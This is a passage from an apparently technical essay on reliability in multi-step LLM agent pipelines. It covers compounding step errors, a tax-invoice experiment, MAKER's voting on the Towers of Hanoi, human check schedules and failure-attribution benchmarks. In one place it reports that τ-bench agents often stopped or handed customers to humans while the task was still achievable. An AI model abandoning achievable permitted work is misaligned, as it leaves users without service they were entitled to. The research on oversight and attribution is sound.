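Five steps that are each right 95 per cent of the time give $0.95^5$, or about 0.77. Twenty such steps give 0.36.

Checks between steps can raise these figures. Santos writes the accuracy of a step after checking as

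$$\tilde{p}_i = p_i + (1 - p_i)\,q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the chance that a check catches a wrong output and a retry corrects it. This is the earlier formula for repairing whole runs, applied to one step. If $q_i$ is 0.6, each step rises from 0.95 to 0.98, and the chain of five from 0.77 to 0.90.

This calculation assumes that corrections arrive before the next step uses the record and that checks never introduce errors into a correct record. It also assumes that checks can detect the errors, though $q_i$ may be close to zero for records that are well-formed but false.

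Checking each step isn't always better than checking once at the end. If an overseer caught and repaired 60 per cent of wrong runs at the end, accuracy would be 0.91, slightly higher than with a check after every step, because step-by-step checking requires two successful repairs for a run with two separate errors. Checking steps separately helps when it makes errors easier to catch or fix. In this example, redoing one step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for redoing the whole chain.

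Real steps are rarely independent, but there is a way around this. If a designer measures each step's accuracy only on runs where all the earlier steps were right, the product is exact. In Santos's five-worker version, 6 of 200 runs first went wrong at the jurisdiction step, 1 at the rate lookup and 39 at the reverse-charge step. These counts imply accuracies of 0.97, 0.995 and 0.80 for those steps and 1 for the other two, which multiply to 0.77. (This and the next calculation are illustrative.)

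That is the same overall accuracy as five steps at 0.95, but almost all the loss comes from the reverse-charge step. Repairing 60 per cent of the mistakes there would raise overall accuracy to 0.89, while repairing the same share at the jurisdiction step would raise it only to 0.78.

### The same tax decisions with one to five workers

The formulas don't show how $p_i$ changes when a designer divides the work differently. Santos's experiment measured the combined effect by changing only which worker made which decisions. The tools, record formats, checks and model (Claude Haiku 4.5) stayed the same. The experiment had 4,400 runs, including 1,000 for the main comparison below. Providers charge for tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

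| Version | Accuracy | 95% interval | Tokens per case | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no orchestrator | 0.755 | 0.665–0.840 | 11,899 | 11.8 s |
| One worker | 0.720 | 0.625–0.810 | 11,317 | 12.1 s |
| Two workers | 0.830 | 0.750–0.910 | 14,590 | 15.8 s |
| Three workers | 0.830 | 0.745–0.915 | 13,591 | 16.7 s |
| Five workers | 0.770 | 0.685–0.855 | 15,845 | 18.4 s |

The middle versions did best, but not by enough to meet the standard Santos had set before seeing the results. At least one of them had to beat both the one-worker and the five-worker version, with a 95 per cent interval for each difference that excluded zero. Two workers beat one by 11 points (interval 1 to 21) and beat five by 6 points, but the second interval (−0.5 to 12.5) just includes zero. Santos therefore reports that the results did not support the hypothesis that a middle size is best, and estimates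 that a proper test would need about 90 cases instead of 40.

The place where runs first went wrong changed more clearly with the division.

| First wrong decision (of 200 runs) | Jurisdiction | Rate | Reverse charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 30 | 0 | 19 | 49 |
| One worker | 23 | 0 | 33 | 56 |
| Two workers | 0 | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| Three workers | 7 | 10 | 17 | 34 |
| Five workers | 6 | 1 | 39 | 46 |

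Santos describes jurisdiction as the weak point of the wide versions. This fits the single agent better than the one-worker version, where most of the first mistakes were at the reverse-charge step. Dividing the work in two removed the jurisdiction mistakes but introduced some at the rate lookup. With five workers, most failures were at the last step, where the worker has to reconcile four records it didn't produce.

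The best step size also seems to depend on the type of invoice. A single worker did best on domestic sales, getting 96 per cent right. On sales between businesses in different countries, three workers got 92 per cent right, compared with 70 per cent for one worker and 62 per cent for five. These figures are rough because there were only ten cases of each kind, but they show that a division can do well on average and still suit some inputs badly.

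Another possible explanation is that the two-worker version did better because it used more tokens. Santos tested this by giving the single agent a longer prompt with worked examples and room for intermediate notes. The single agent's token use rose to 13,230 per case, within 10 per cent of the two-worker version's, but its accuracy reached only 0.765. That is 6.5 points below the two-worker version, with an interval for the difference from −16.5 to +2.5 points. Under the rule set in advance, Santos has to report that the extra tokens could explain the whole advantage. I lean towards thinking the division of work mattered, because the single agent gained so little from its extra tokens, but 40 cases are too few to be sure.

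### Timeouts and false records

Santos planted failures in the remaining 3,000 runs. In one set, the worker responsible for a chosen decision timed out and returned nothing. In another, the rate table was briefly unavailable in 8 of the 40 cases. The third set contained the well-formed false records described earlier.

| Accuracy | Nothing planted | Timeout | Rate table unavailable | False record |
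|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.780 | 0.560 |
| One worker | 0.720 | 0.880 | 0.705 | 0.405 |
| Two workers | 0.830 | 0.810 | 0.840 | 0.345 |
| Three workers | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.840 | 0.345 |
| Five workers | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.810 | 0.310 |

Every version coped with timeouts and outages, because a missing output is easy to detect and a retry usually supplies it. False records did much more damage, especially to the versions with several workers. The two-worker and three-worker versions each lost 48.5 points, the five-worker version lost 46 and finished with the lowest accuracy, and the one-worker version lost 31.5. Santos's explanation is that later workers treat a checked record as fact, so a boundary passes on false information as cleanly as good information.

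The oddest result is that timeouts made the one-worker version 16 points more accurate. With timeouts, it used about 2.9 times its normal number of tokens. Santos suggests that restarting the whole task produced several complete attempts for the checks to select from, but this is a guess made after the fact and is somewhat hard to reconcile with how easily false records passed the same checks.

### A million steps of one move each

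Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided a task far more finely, and had no errors, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move the stack from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER used a separate step for each.

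Even a very reliable step is not good enough for a chain this long. If one move in a thousand were wrong, a run would contain about a thousand errors. MAKER therefore asks the model for the same move several times, until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

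Suppose $p$ is 0.999. With a lead of two votes, the chance of getting every move right is about 35 per cent. With a lead of three, it is 99.9 per cent. (These figures are illustrative, but three is also the lead that Meyerson and colleagues used.)

MAKER also discards responses that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format before counting votes. Error rates rose from roughly one in a thousand for short responses to about one in ten for those above 700 tokens, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. Discarding badly formatted responses also worked better than repairing them, since repairs led to more moves where the first two votes were both wrong. A tax pipeline could use the same two checks, since neither requires the right answer.

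According to Meyerson and colleagues, putting more moves in each call makes voting exponentially more expensive, because two votes agree only if every move in them matches. With $m$ moves per call, the cost grows by a factor of about $1/p^{m-1}$, where $p$ is the chance of getting each move right. If $p$ is 0.999, the cost rises by 10 per cent at 100 moves per call, by a factor of 2.7 at 1,000 and by a factor of about 22,000 at 10,000. An accurate model could therefore handle a fair number of moves per call at little extra cost. But the formula assumes that the error rate stays the same as calls get longer, and Meyerson and colleagues expect it to rise.

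Several features of the puzzle make this approach possible, and the tax task has only some of them.

| What MAKER relies on | Towers of Hanoi | Tax task |
|---|---|---|
| A known method | The prompt gives a rule that determines every move | There are rules, but matching a description to a category takes judgement |
| A small, complete state | The disk positions and the previous move | The invoice and up to four earlier records |
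| Answers that can be compared exactly | A move is three numbers | Categories and countries match exactly, but explanations don't |
| A steady error rate | About the same however many disks there are | Very different from one decision to another |
| A right answer that is more common than any wrong one | True of every move, though one needed 18 votes | False if the model usually misreads a description |

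The last feature matters most. If the model labels "training manuals" correctly only 40 per cent of the time, requiring a three-vote lead reduces its accuracy to 23 per cent, because voting favours the more common answer. Extra votes also help less when the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

The puzzle tests a model's ability to carry out a plan but not to make one. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also had models vote on how to divide multiplication problems. The system solved every five-digit problem in the test and about 95 per cent of the six-digit ones. Like the puzzle, these problems have exact answers, so we can learn little from them about tasks such as choosing a rerouting strategy for trains.

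No person could read a million records, so MAKER depends on automatic checks at every boundary. Checks by a person take time, so the designer has to decide how many steps to run before each one.

### When people should check an agent

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use three existing agents for tasks such as booking a trip or editing an image. Participants usually checked only the final result, and seven of the eight disliked this. Checking every step was no better, and one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself".

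When a result looked wrong, most participants confirmed that there was a problem, read through the steps from the beginning to diagnose it, corrected the first wrong step, and waited for the agent to redo the rest. In 5 of the 40 trials, participants failed to identify an error, in some cases because they expected the agent to fix its own mistake later.

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for the expected time to finish a task. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step $i$ and will next check after step $j$. If the times are the same for every step, the formula is

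$$T(i,j) = t_c + P\,T^*(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} F_m\left[(m-i)\,t_d + t_f + (j-m+1)\,t_r + T^*(m-1)\right].$$

Here $t_c$ is the time a check takes, $t_d$ the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, $t_f$ the time to explain the correction, and $t_r$ the time for the agent to redo a step. $P$ is the chance that every step since the last check is right, and $F_m$ the chance that step $m$ is the first wrong one. $T^*$ is the expected remaining time from a given step with the best choice of later checks. A program finds the best schedule by working backwards from the end of the task.

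The formula assumes that results are clearly right or wrong and that users notice every error when they check. In simulations of a 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after almost every step when steps were right 70 per cent of the time or less, and only a final check when they were right 99 per cent of the time. If a few neighbouring steps were unusually unreliable, the best schedule had more checks among them. Checks were further apart when checking was slower, or when diagnosing errors or redoing steps was quicker.

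In the main study, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. They did each task once with the calculated intermediate checks and once with only a final check. The average time was 13.54 per cent lower with the intermediate checks (228.9 seconds, down from 264.7), and 39 participants (81 per cent) preferred them.

Intermediate checks cut the time taken by about 29 per cent when the error came early and by 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 per cent when the error came late. A late error leaves little work to redo, so the earlier checks mostly added time.

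The user spent about 78 per cent of the total time waiting for the agent to work, so the savings would probably be smaller with a faster agent. Each check took 38 per cent less time when there were intermediate checks, because the user had fewer new steps to consider.

A single final check is also a fairly weak baseline. In further simulations by Zhou and colleagues, randomly placed checks were nearly as fast as the calculated schedule when the number of checks was right. Getting the number roughly right therefore seems to matter more than placing each check exactly.

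### An example of check spacing

A simpler calculation shows why there is a best number of steps between checks. (All the figures in the rest of this section are illustrative.) Suppose each step takes 1 unit of work and fails with probability 0.05, and each check takes 5 units. A reviewer checks after every $k$ steps and always notices an error. If there is one, the pipeline redoes the whole block and the reviewer checks it again.

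One attempt at a block costs $k + 5$ and succeeds with probability $0.95^k$, so it takes $1/0.95^k$ attempts on average. The expected cost per completed step is

$$\frac{k+5}{k \times 0.95^k}.$$

| Steps between checks ($k$) | Chance that a block is right | Cost per completed step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 6.32 |
| 3 | 86% | 3.11 |
| 5 | 77% | 2.58 |
| 8 | 66% | 2.45 |
| 12 | 54% | 2.62 |
| 20 | 36% | 3.49 |
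| 50 | 8% | 14.30 |

Blocks of eight steps take the least total effort. With very short blocks, most of the effort goes into checking, and with very long ones, most goes into redoing failed work. Any length from 5 to 12 steps takes at most about 7 per cent more effort than eight, so a designer doesn't need precise estimates.

The best spacing does change when the error rate or the cost of checking changes a lot.

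| Chance that a step fails | Cost of a check | Best spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 3 steps |
| 0.05 | 1 | 4 steps |
| 0.05 | 5 | 8 steps |
| 0.05 | 20 | 12 steps |
| 0.01 | 5 | 20 steps |

If the reviewer could also identify the first wrong step at no extra cost, the pipeline could keep the steps before it and restart from that step. The best spacing would then be about 12 steps, and the cost per completed step would fall from 2.45 to 1.95. Good records at the boundaries can therefore be useful even if nobody reads them until something goes wrong.

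The calculation treats each new attempt as independent of the last, so it doesn't cover faults that recur on every attempt.

### When checks miss errors

The assumption that reviewers notice every error is much less realistic. Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed only 39 per cent of silent defects, for example. Suppose a reviewer notices a wrong block with probability $r$ and accepts it otherwise. The cost per accepted step becomes

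$$\frac{k+5}{k\left[1 - r\,(1 - 0.95^k)\right]}.$$

The next table applies this to a task of 40 steps with a check after every eight.

| Wrong blocks that the reviewer notices | Cost per accepted step | Chance that the finished task is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.45 | 100% |
| 90% | 2.33 | 78% |
| 60% | 2.04 | 40% |
| 30% | 1.81 | 22% |

A reviewer who catches fewer errors makes the process look cheaper, because the pipeline redoes less work. A company that tracked only time and cost might conclude that its reviews had become more efficient when in fact they had stopped catching errors.

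Checking more often hardly helps if the reviewer still notices 60 per cent of errors. Checking after every step instead of every eight then triples the cost from 2.04 to 6.19, but raises the chance of a correct result only from 40 to 43 per cent. Shorter blocks help much more if they make errors easier to see. If the reviewer notices 90 per cent of wrong blocks when reading four steps at a time instead of eight, the cost rises from 2.04 to 2.70 and the chance of a correct result doubles to 80 per cent.

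Nobody has shown that shorter blocks improve detection this much. Zhou and colleagues found that people checked shorter blocks faster, but did not report whether those people missed fewer errors. A designer could test this by planting a few known errors in blocks of different lengths and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Time is also a poor measure of the harm from a mistake that can't be undone. An agent might delete a file or send an email to the wrong person well before the next scheduled check. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check before such high-stakes actions, no matter how reliable the agent is estimated to be.

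## Tracing a wrong result to the step that caused it

When a check reveals a wrong result, somebody still has to work out which step caused it, a task researchers call failure attribution. It is hardest in long runs, where several steps may have made mistakes and many others worked correctly from bad records. The two common definitions of the responsible step can identify different steps in the same run.

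### Decisive errors and inevitable failures

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the decisive error. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake at step $t$, replace it with a correct action, keep everything before it and adjust the later steps to match. If $\tau^{(t)}$ is the corrected run, the responsible step is

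$$t_{\text{decisive}} = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}.$$

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point where failure becomes inevitable. If $\tau_{\le t}$ is the run up to and including step $t$, and $c$ is any way the system could continue from there, the responsible step is

$$t_{\text{inevitable}} = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau_{\le t} + c) = 1 \text{ for every } c\,\}.$$

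Suppose a six-step version of the tax pipeline handles the training manuals. Step 4 reviews the category and can send it back for another try. Steps 5 and 6 don't receive the line descriptions.

| Step | What it did | Would changing this step alone save the run? | Can the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | Copied it correctly | Nothing to change | Yes |
| 2. Classification | Called the manuals a training service | Yes | Yes, if step 4 sends the category back |
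| 3. Jurisdiction | Chose country A, which is right for a service | No, the rate would still be one for training | Yes, if step 4 sends the category back |
| 4. Review | Approved the category | Yes | No |
| 5. Rate lookup | Returned 20 per cent | No, the tax would still go to A | No |
| 6. Bill | Charged €200, as the records implied | Only if somebody wrote in the right bill | No |

Steps 2 and 4 both contained errors, and correcting either would have prevented the failure. The error in step 2 is the decisive one because it came first. But failure became inevitable only at step 4, when the wrong category passed review.

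Chen and colleagues blame a later step only if that step is meant to catch such errors. Without the review, no step after classification could have caught the mistake, so step 2 would be at fault under both definitions. Adding a check can therefore change which step is blamed, even though the original mistake is the same.

An overseer should record both steps, because fixing only one would leave either a classification step that repeats its mistakes or a reviewer that approves false categories.

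Both definitions are hard to apply literally. To use the first, people would need to know what would have happened in a run that never took place. The second covers every possible continuation, and a model that samples its words could reach the right answer by chance from almost any point, so people have to decide which continuations are realistic.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested mechanically whether an agent's actions had made failure inevitable. They used τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated airline or retail customers and success depends on the final state of a database. After each change the agent made to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. At least one change made this impossible in only 66 of 596 failed runs (11 per cent).

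In most of the other runs, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still achievable. No step in such a run made failure inevitable, so Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up, a choice they call a convention.

### Finding the step by halving

An overseer with good records can start at the boundary in the middle of a run instead of reading from the beginning. If the record there is right, the fault must be in the second half, and if it is wrong, the fault must be in the first. They then check the middle of the faulty half and repeat this until one step is left. Programmers use the same search to find the change that broke a program.

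Suppose a run has 16 steps and the fault is in step 11. (The calculations in this subsection are illustrative.)

| Check | Boundary | Record | Steps still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After step 8 | Right | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | After step 12 | Wrong | 9 to 12 |
| 3 | After step 10 | Right | 11 and 12 |
| 4 | After step 11 | Wrong | 11 |

Binary search can find the faulty step in a run of $n$ steps with about $\log_2 n$ checks, so a 16-step run takes four. The 1,048,575-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle that MAKER solved would take 20 checks.

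The search works only if every boundary before the fault looks right and every boundary after it looks wrong. Masking, where a later step gives the right output despite an earlier error, breaks this pattern. Suppose the supplier and the customer are both in country A, and the classification step again labels the manuals a service. The jurisdiction step still correctly selects A, because the answer is the same for goods and services. The rate lookup then returns 20 per cent instead of A's lower rate for printed matter.

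A reviewer who checks only the country midway through this run finds nothing wrong and moves on to the later steps. The search then ends at the rate lookup, even though the lookup returned the correct rate for the category it received. To avoid this, the reviewer should check everything that later steps can read at that point, including the category, not just the newest record.

One wrong verdict from a reviewer also sends the search into the half without the fault. If each verdict is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four are right only 66 per cent of the time. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts at each boundary would raise this to 89 per cent, but could take up to 12 verdicts instead of four.

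Reviewers' mistakes are probably not so evenly spread, since people tend to accept wrong records that look well-formed. Suppose a reviewer accepts every correct record but catches only 60 per cent of wrong ones. If the fault is in step 16, every record checked is correct and the search always succeeds. If it is in step 1, the reviewer must catch four wrong records in a row, and the search succeeds 13 per cent of the time. Averaged over all 16 positions, the success rate is 41 per cent, and every failed search ends at a step after the faulty one.

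### The first scores on Who&When

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, the first benchmark for automated attribution. It has 184 failed runs from 127 systems, on questions that mostly require searching the web and combining what the agents find. In 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps, an algorithm assembled a new team of agents for each question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and have up to 130 steps.

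Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and the decisive error. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels and settled these by discussion.

GPT-4o then tried to find the same answers in three ways. It read the whole log at once, judged the steps one by one until it found a mistake, or repeatedly halved the log to narrow the search. The table shows its accuracy without access to the correct answer to the original question.

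| | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On short runs, all three methods identified the right step less often than random guessing. The usually quoted scores, 53.5 per cent for agents and 14.2 per cent for steps, are the best averages over runs with and without the correct answer. On the longest runs, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero.

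The poor result for halving is weak evidence against the search described above. GPT-4o read a stretch of the log and guessed which half contained the mistake, rather than comparing the record at one boundary with the truth.

The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the Magentic-One agent that most often caused failures. A designer could use a count of failures by agent to decide which agent to work on first, even without trusting the result for any particular run.

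### Why naming the agent is easier

The responsible agent is easier to identify than the faulty step, mainly because there are fewer agents than steps. In Magentic-One, for example, each agent may act dozens of times in a run. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent, because the same agent acted at both steps.

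Agents also have roles, which give clues that individual steps don't. If the final answer contains an outdated price, the web-browsing agent is an obvious place to look, but working out which of its 30 page visits went wrong takes much more reading. People, too, find it harder to identify the faulty step than the faulty agent. When experts independently labelled Chen and colleagues' runs, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

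Knowing which agent made a mistake often isn't enough to repair it, because the overseer still has to find the record to correct. In a pipeline like Santos's five-worker version, if each worker runs only once, identifying the worker also identifies the step. This is an advantage of giving each decision its own worker, though it doesn't make the worker's mistake any easier to recognise.

### Current results

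Scores have risen a lot since 2025. The table gives step accuracy on Who&When. The models in the first three rows did not see the correct answer, and those in the last three seem not to have seen it either.

| | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the three GPT-4o methods, 2025 | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| Dependency graph, with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| Error-propagation tracing, with GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
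| Claude Opus 4.8, plain prompt | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, plain prompt | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, plain prompt | 52.4% | 35.7% |

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the graph result, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the tracing result. Zheng and colleagues tested the newer models on only part of the benchmark. Their percentages imply 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 and the other two differ by only one run on the long ones.

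Some newer methods locate errors without asking a language model for a verdict. In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a language model only to turn each step into a list of numbers, which a small trained network then scores for errors. They report that the method beats their strongest baseline by 4.8 points on short runs and 10.4 on long ones, and takes 0.61 seconds on a short run.

Naagarajan and Streif warn that a method can sometimes score well without understanding the run. On three of their τ-bench sets, a rule that always named the last step was right 67, 88 and 96 per cent of the time, because most labels marked the point where the agent gave up. On Who&When, the same rule is right on 12 per cent of the long runs, more than any of the original GPT-4o methods. Always naming the first step is right on 16 per cent of the short runs. The best current methods score far above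 both figures, so they must be using some of the runs' content.

Scores also fall when a model's definition of the decisive step differs from the one used for labelling. On two of the τ-bench sets, Mistral-Small-24B chose the labelled step 41 per cent of the time on one and 5 per cent on the other. After Naagarajan and Streif told it that giving up counts as the decisive step, its scores rose to 85 and 31 per cent.

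Newer benchmarks may not settle on one definition either. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests a system on 1,750 multi-agent runs from a successor called Who&When Pro. It describes the decisive step as the one where failure becomes unrecoverable, which is closer to Chen and colleagues' definition than to the original. The paper excludes single-agent runs because attribution on those is nearly saturated. According to *BLADE* (2026), the labels in one part of Who&When Pro give only an agent and a round of debate, so any turn by that agent in that round counts as correct.

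### Recording inputs as well as outputs

Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21 per cent of the runs, the missing inputs prevent a developer from reliably identifying the cause of the wrong result.

Santos's early specification, for example, left the invoice lines out of the last tax worker's inputs. A log of outputs alone would show only that the amount was missing, so the worker would appear to be at fault. A log that also included the worker's inputs would show that it never received the lines.

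Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called TraceElephant to measure how much this matters. They placed software between the agents and their models to capture every request and response, and collected 220 failed runs from three systems. An AI agent that had been given the correct answer to the original task then searched each log for the step that caused the failure, with different parts of the log removed.

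| What the log contained | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No system information | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

System information here means the task instruction, the agents' configuration and the system's design and code. The paper's headline 76 per cent improvement in step accuracy compares the first row with the last. Adding only the inputs to a log that already has system information raises step accuracy from 19 to 30 per cent, an improvement of about 58 per cent. That is still a large gain, and a designer can get it by saving more data.

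Early mistakes were hard to find even with full logs. In Magentic-One runs, the attribution agent located 52 per cent of the failures in the last third but only 8 per cent of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that planning mistakes may show no symptoms until much later. Letting the attribution method rerun parts of the task to check suspected mistakes raised overall step accuracy only from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent.

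### Dependency graphs and flat logs

A flat log lists steps in order, but a step may have used an output from 20 steps earlier and nothing in between. A dependency graph shows which outputs each step used, so a reviewer can work backwards from the wrong result to a step that received correct inputs and produced a wrong output. If the rate is wrong in the tax task, for example, the reviewer can ignore the exemption check, because the rate lookup doesn't use its record. They check the country and the category, find that the category is wrong, and see that the invoice it was based on is correct, so the error came from the step that assigned the category.

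Wang and colleagues automate this with a system called CHIEF. A language model divides the log into subtasks, summarises what each agent saw and did, and links steps that share data. It also writes criteria for a correct result in each subtask. CHIEF then works backwards through the subtasks to find those that fail their criteria, and rules out mistakes that came from earlier steps or that a later step corrected.

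To find out how much the graph contributes, Wang and colleagues tested it without the other stages. In this test, the model had the correct answer to the original question.

| | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat log | 61.1% | 13.5% | 50.0% | 5.2% |
| Graph only | 66.7% | 24.6% | 37.9% | 19.0% |
| Full method | 76.8% | 52.0% | 77.6% | 29.3% |

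The graph clearly helped the model find the faulty step, but on long runs the model identified the responsible agent less often than with the flat log. Wang and colleagues think the dense graph overloaded the model when the model had no procedure for using it. Much of the full method's gain, especially on short runs, comes from the procedure.

Liao and colleagues found something similar with a method that traces how an error spreads along dependencies, shortlists up to four suspect steps, and then asks which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. When they replaced the tracing with a direct request for suspect steps but kept the final question, step accuracy fell from 50.0 to 29.4 per cent on short runs and from 32.8 to 19.0 per cent on long ones.

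CHIEF's results may not carry over to new kinds of task, because its model is given worked solutions to other questions from the collections that Who&When draws on, and a designer with a new kind of task wouldn't have these. Methods that don't use graphs can also work. Wang and colleagues report that FAMAS, which reruns a failed task many times and compares the runs statistically, found the faulty step in 41.4 per cent of long runs. That is higher than CHIEF's 29.3 per cent, though FAMAS used nearly eight times as many tokens and did much worse on short runs.

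The newest models also do about as well with a plain prompt as older ones did with a graph. Strong models may be able to infer the dependencies without a graph, or a graph might improve their results too. Neither graph study tested GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.

Both studies have a model reconstruct the graph from the log, and Wang and colleagues list invented links as a risk. A pipeline with explicit boundaries can avoid this risk because its orchestrator can save a list of the records it gives each step. A graph built from those lists would show which records a step could have used, but not which ones influenced its answer.

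### What happens inside the models

Zheng and colleagues asked whether models fail at attribution because they can't recognise the faulty step or because they don't report it. They studied seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activations at the end of every step in a log, then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to pick out the faulty step from those activations.

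For every model, the probes found the faulty step more often than the best of three prompting methods did, on both short and long runs. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, for example, the probe was right on 47.6 per cent of short runs and 28.6 per cent of long runs, compared with 14.3 and 7.1 per cent for the best prompting method.

Zheng and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Some heads paid most attention to the faulty step, and others had the most influence on the step number that the model wrote. The researchers suspected that the two groups were poorly connected, so they took a vote among the first group and fed the winning step into the second. This improved step accuracy over prompting for every model. Qwen's rose to 30.2 per cent on short runs, which means its activations had contained a better answer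 than the one it gave when prompted.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark and the prompted models were not. A probe could learn where in a run the labels tend to fall, as well as what a mistake looks like. The study also probed only small models, so large ones may not show the same gap between probing and prompting. For now, an overseer shouldn't take a small model's failure to name a step as evidence that the log lacks the necessary information.

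### Training on the first wrong step

Labels on wrong steps are also useful for training. In process supervision, a model learns from feedback on each step of its reasoning, not just the final answer. The labels may come from people or an automatic procedure. ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which experts marked the earliest wrong step, tests how well models can give such feedback.

Suppose each step before the first wrong one earns +1, the wrong step gets −1, and later steps get nothing. The table applies this to the six-step tax run, with the label in three different places. (The scheme is illustrative.)

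| | Label on step 2 | Label on step 3 | Label on step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, which was wrong | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Jurisdiction, which was right for its input | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Review, which missed the error | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Only a label on step 2 trains the model not to classify manuals as a service. A label on step 3, where the first wrong country appears, does the most harm because it rewards the mistake in step 2 and punishes a correct use of the rules. A label on step 4 punishes a real mistake but still rewards the wrong category. So labels that mark inevitable failure may be useful for training a reviewer but harmful when used to train the steps it reviews.

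Random labelling errors of a step or two should partly cancel out over many runs, but errors won't cancel if labellers regularly mark the step where a fault becomes visible instead of the step that caused it. Similarly, a model trained to find faults from τ-bench's conventional labels could score well by learning to pick the last step.

*AgenTracer* gets labels without relying on a reader's judgement by planting faults at known steps and by replaying failed runs with a corrected action to see whether the result changes. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these labels did better on Who&When than much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. We know exactly where a planted fault is, but it may not resemble the mistakes agents make by themselves.

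## Whether correcting one step corrects the result

An overseer who blames a step for a failure is guessing that the run would have succeeded if that step had gone right. They can test the guess by correcting the step and rerunning the rest of the pipeline. The result often stays wrong, but this doesn't always mean they blamed the wrong step.

### Edit, rerun and evaluate

To repair a run, the overseer edits the faulty record, reruns every step that depends on it, and evaluates the new result. For the tax task, the dependency matrix shows which steps to rerun.

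| Record edited | Steps to rerun, in order |
|---|---|
| Category | Jurisdiction, then rate lookup and exemption check, then reverse charge |
| Country | Rate lookup and exemption check, then reverse charge |
| Rate or exemption | Reverse charge |

In the training manuals case, if the overseer corrected the category but forgot to rerun the jurisdiction step, the rate lookup would find A's rate for printed matter, and the tax would still go to the wrong country.

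A successful rerun doesn't prove that the edit worked, since a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose an unedited rerun succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Even if an edit does nothing, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one of three reruns will succeed, and a 10 per cent chance that at least two will. The overseer should rerun the task several times with the edit and several times without it.

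This procedure corrects one invoice, but the classification step may make the same mistake on the next one. To correct the step for later runs, a designer has to change the step itself, such as its instructions, tools or model. They also have to test the change on invoices that the step already handled correctly. For example, an instruction to treat every line that mentions printing as goods would fix the manuals but misclassify printer repairs.

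### Simulated repairs to an image-captioning system

Permanent changes can take a lot of work, so it helps to know in advance which step is worth improving. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, found a way to estimate this by having people do the work of an improved component. Their system, which predates pipelines of large language models, captioned photographs in three stages. Its language model was an older statistical one that combined words into likely sentences.

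Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk first judged the captions for 1,000 images and found 57.8 per cent satisfactory. In other tasks, workers corrected the output of one component. The system then continued from the corrected output, and workers judged the new captions.

| Component | What it does | What workers corrected | Satisfactory captions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detector | Lists words for what is in the image | Wrong or missing objects and activities | 68.0% |
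| Language model | Writes likely captions from those words, without seeing the image | Captions that were not fluent or made no sense | 59.3% |
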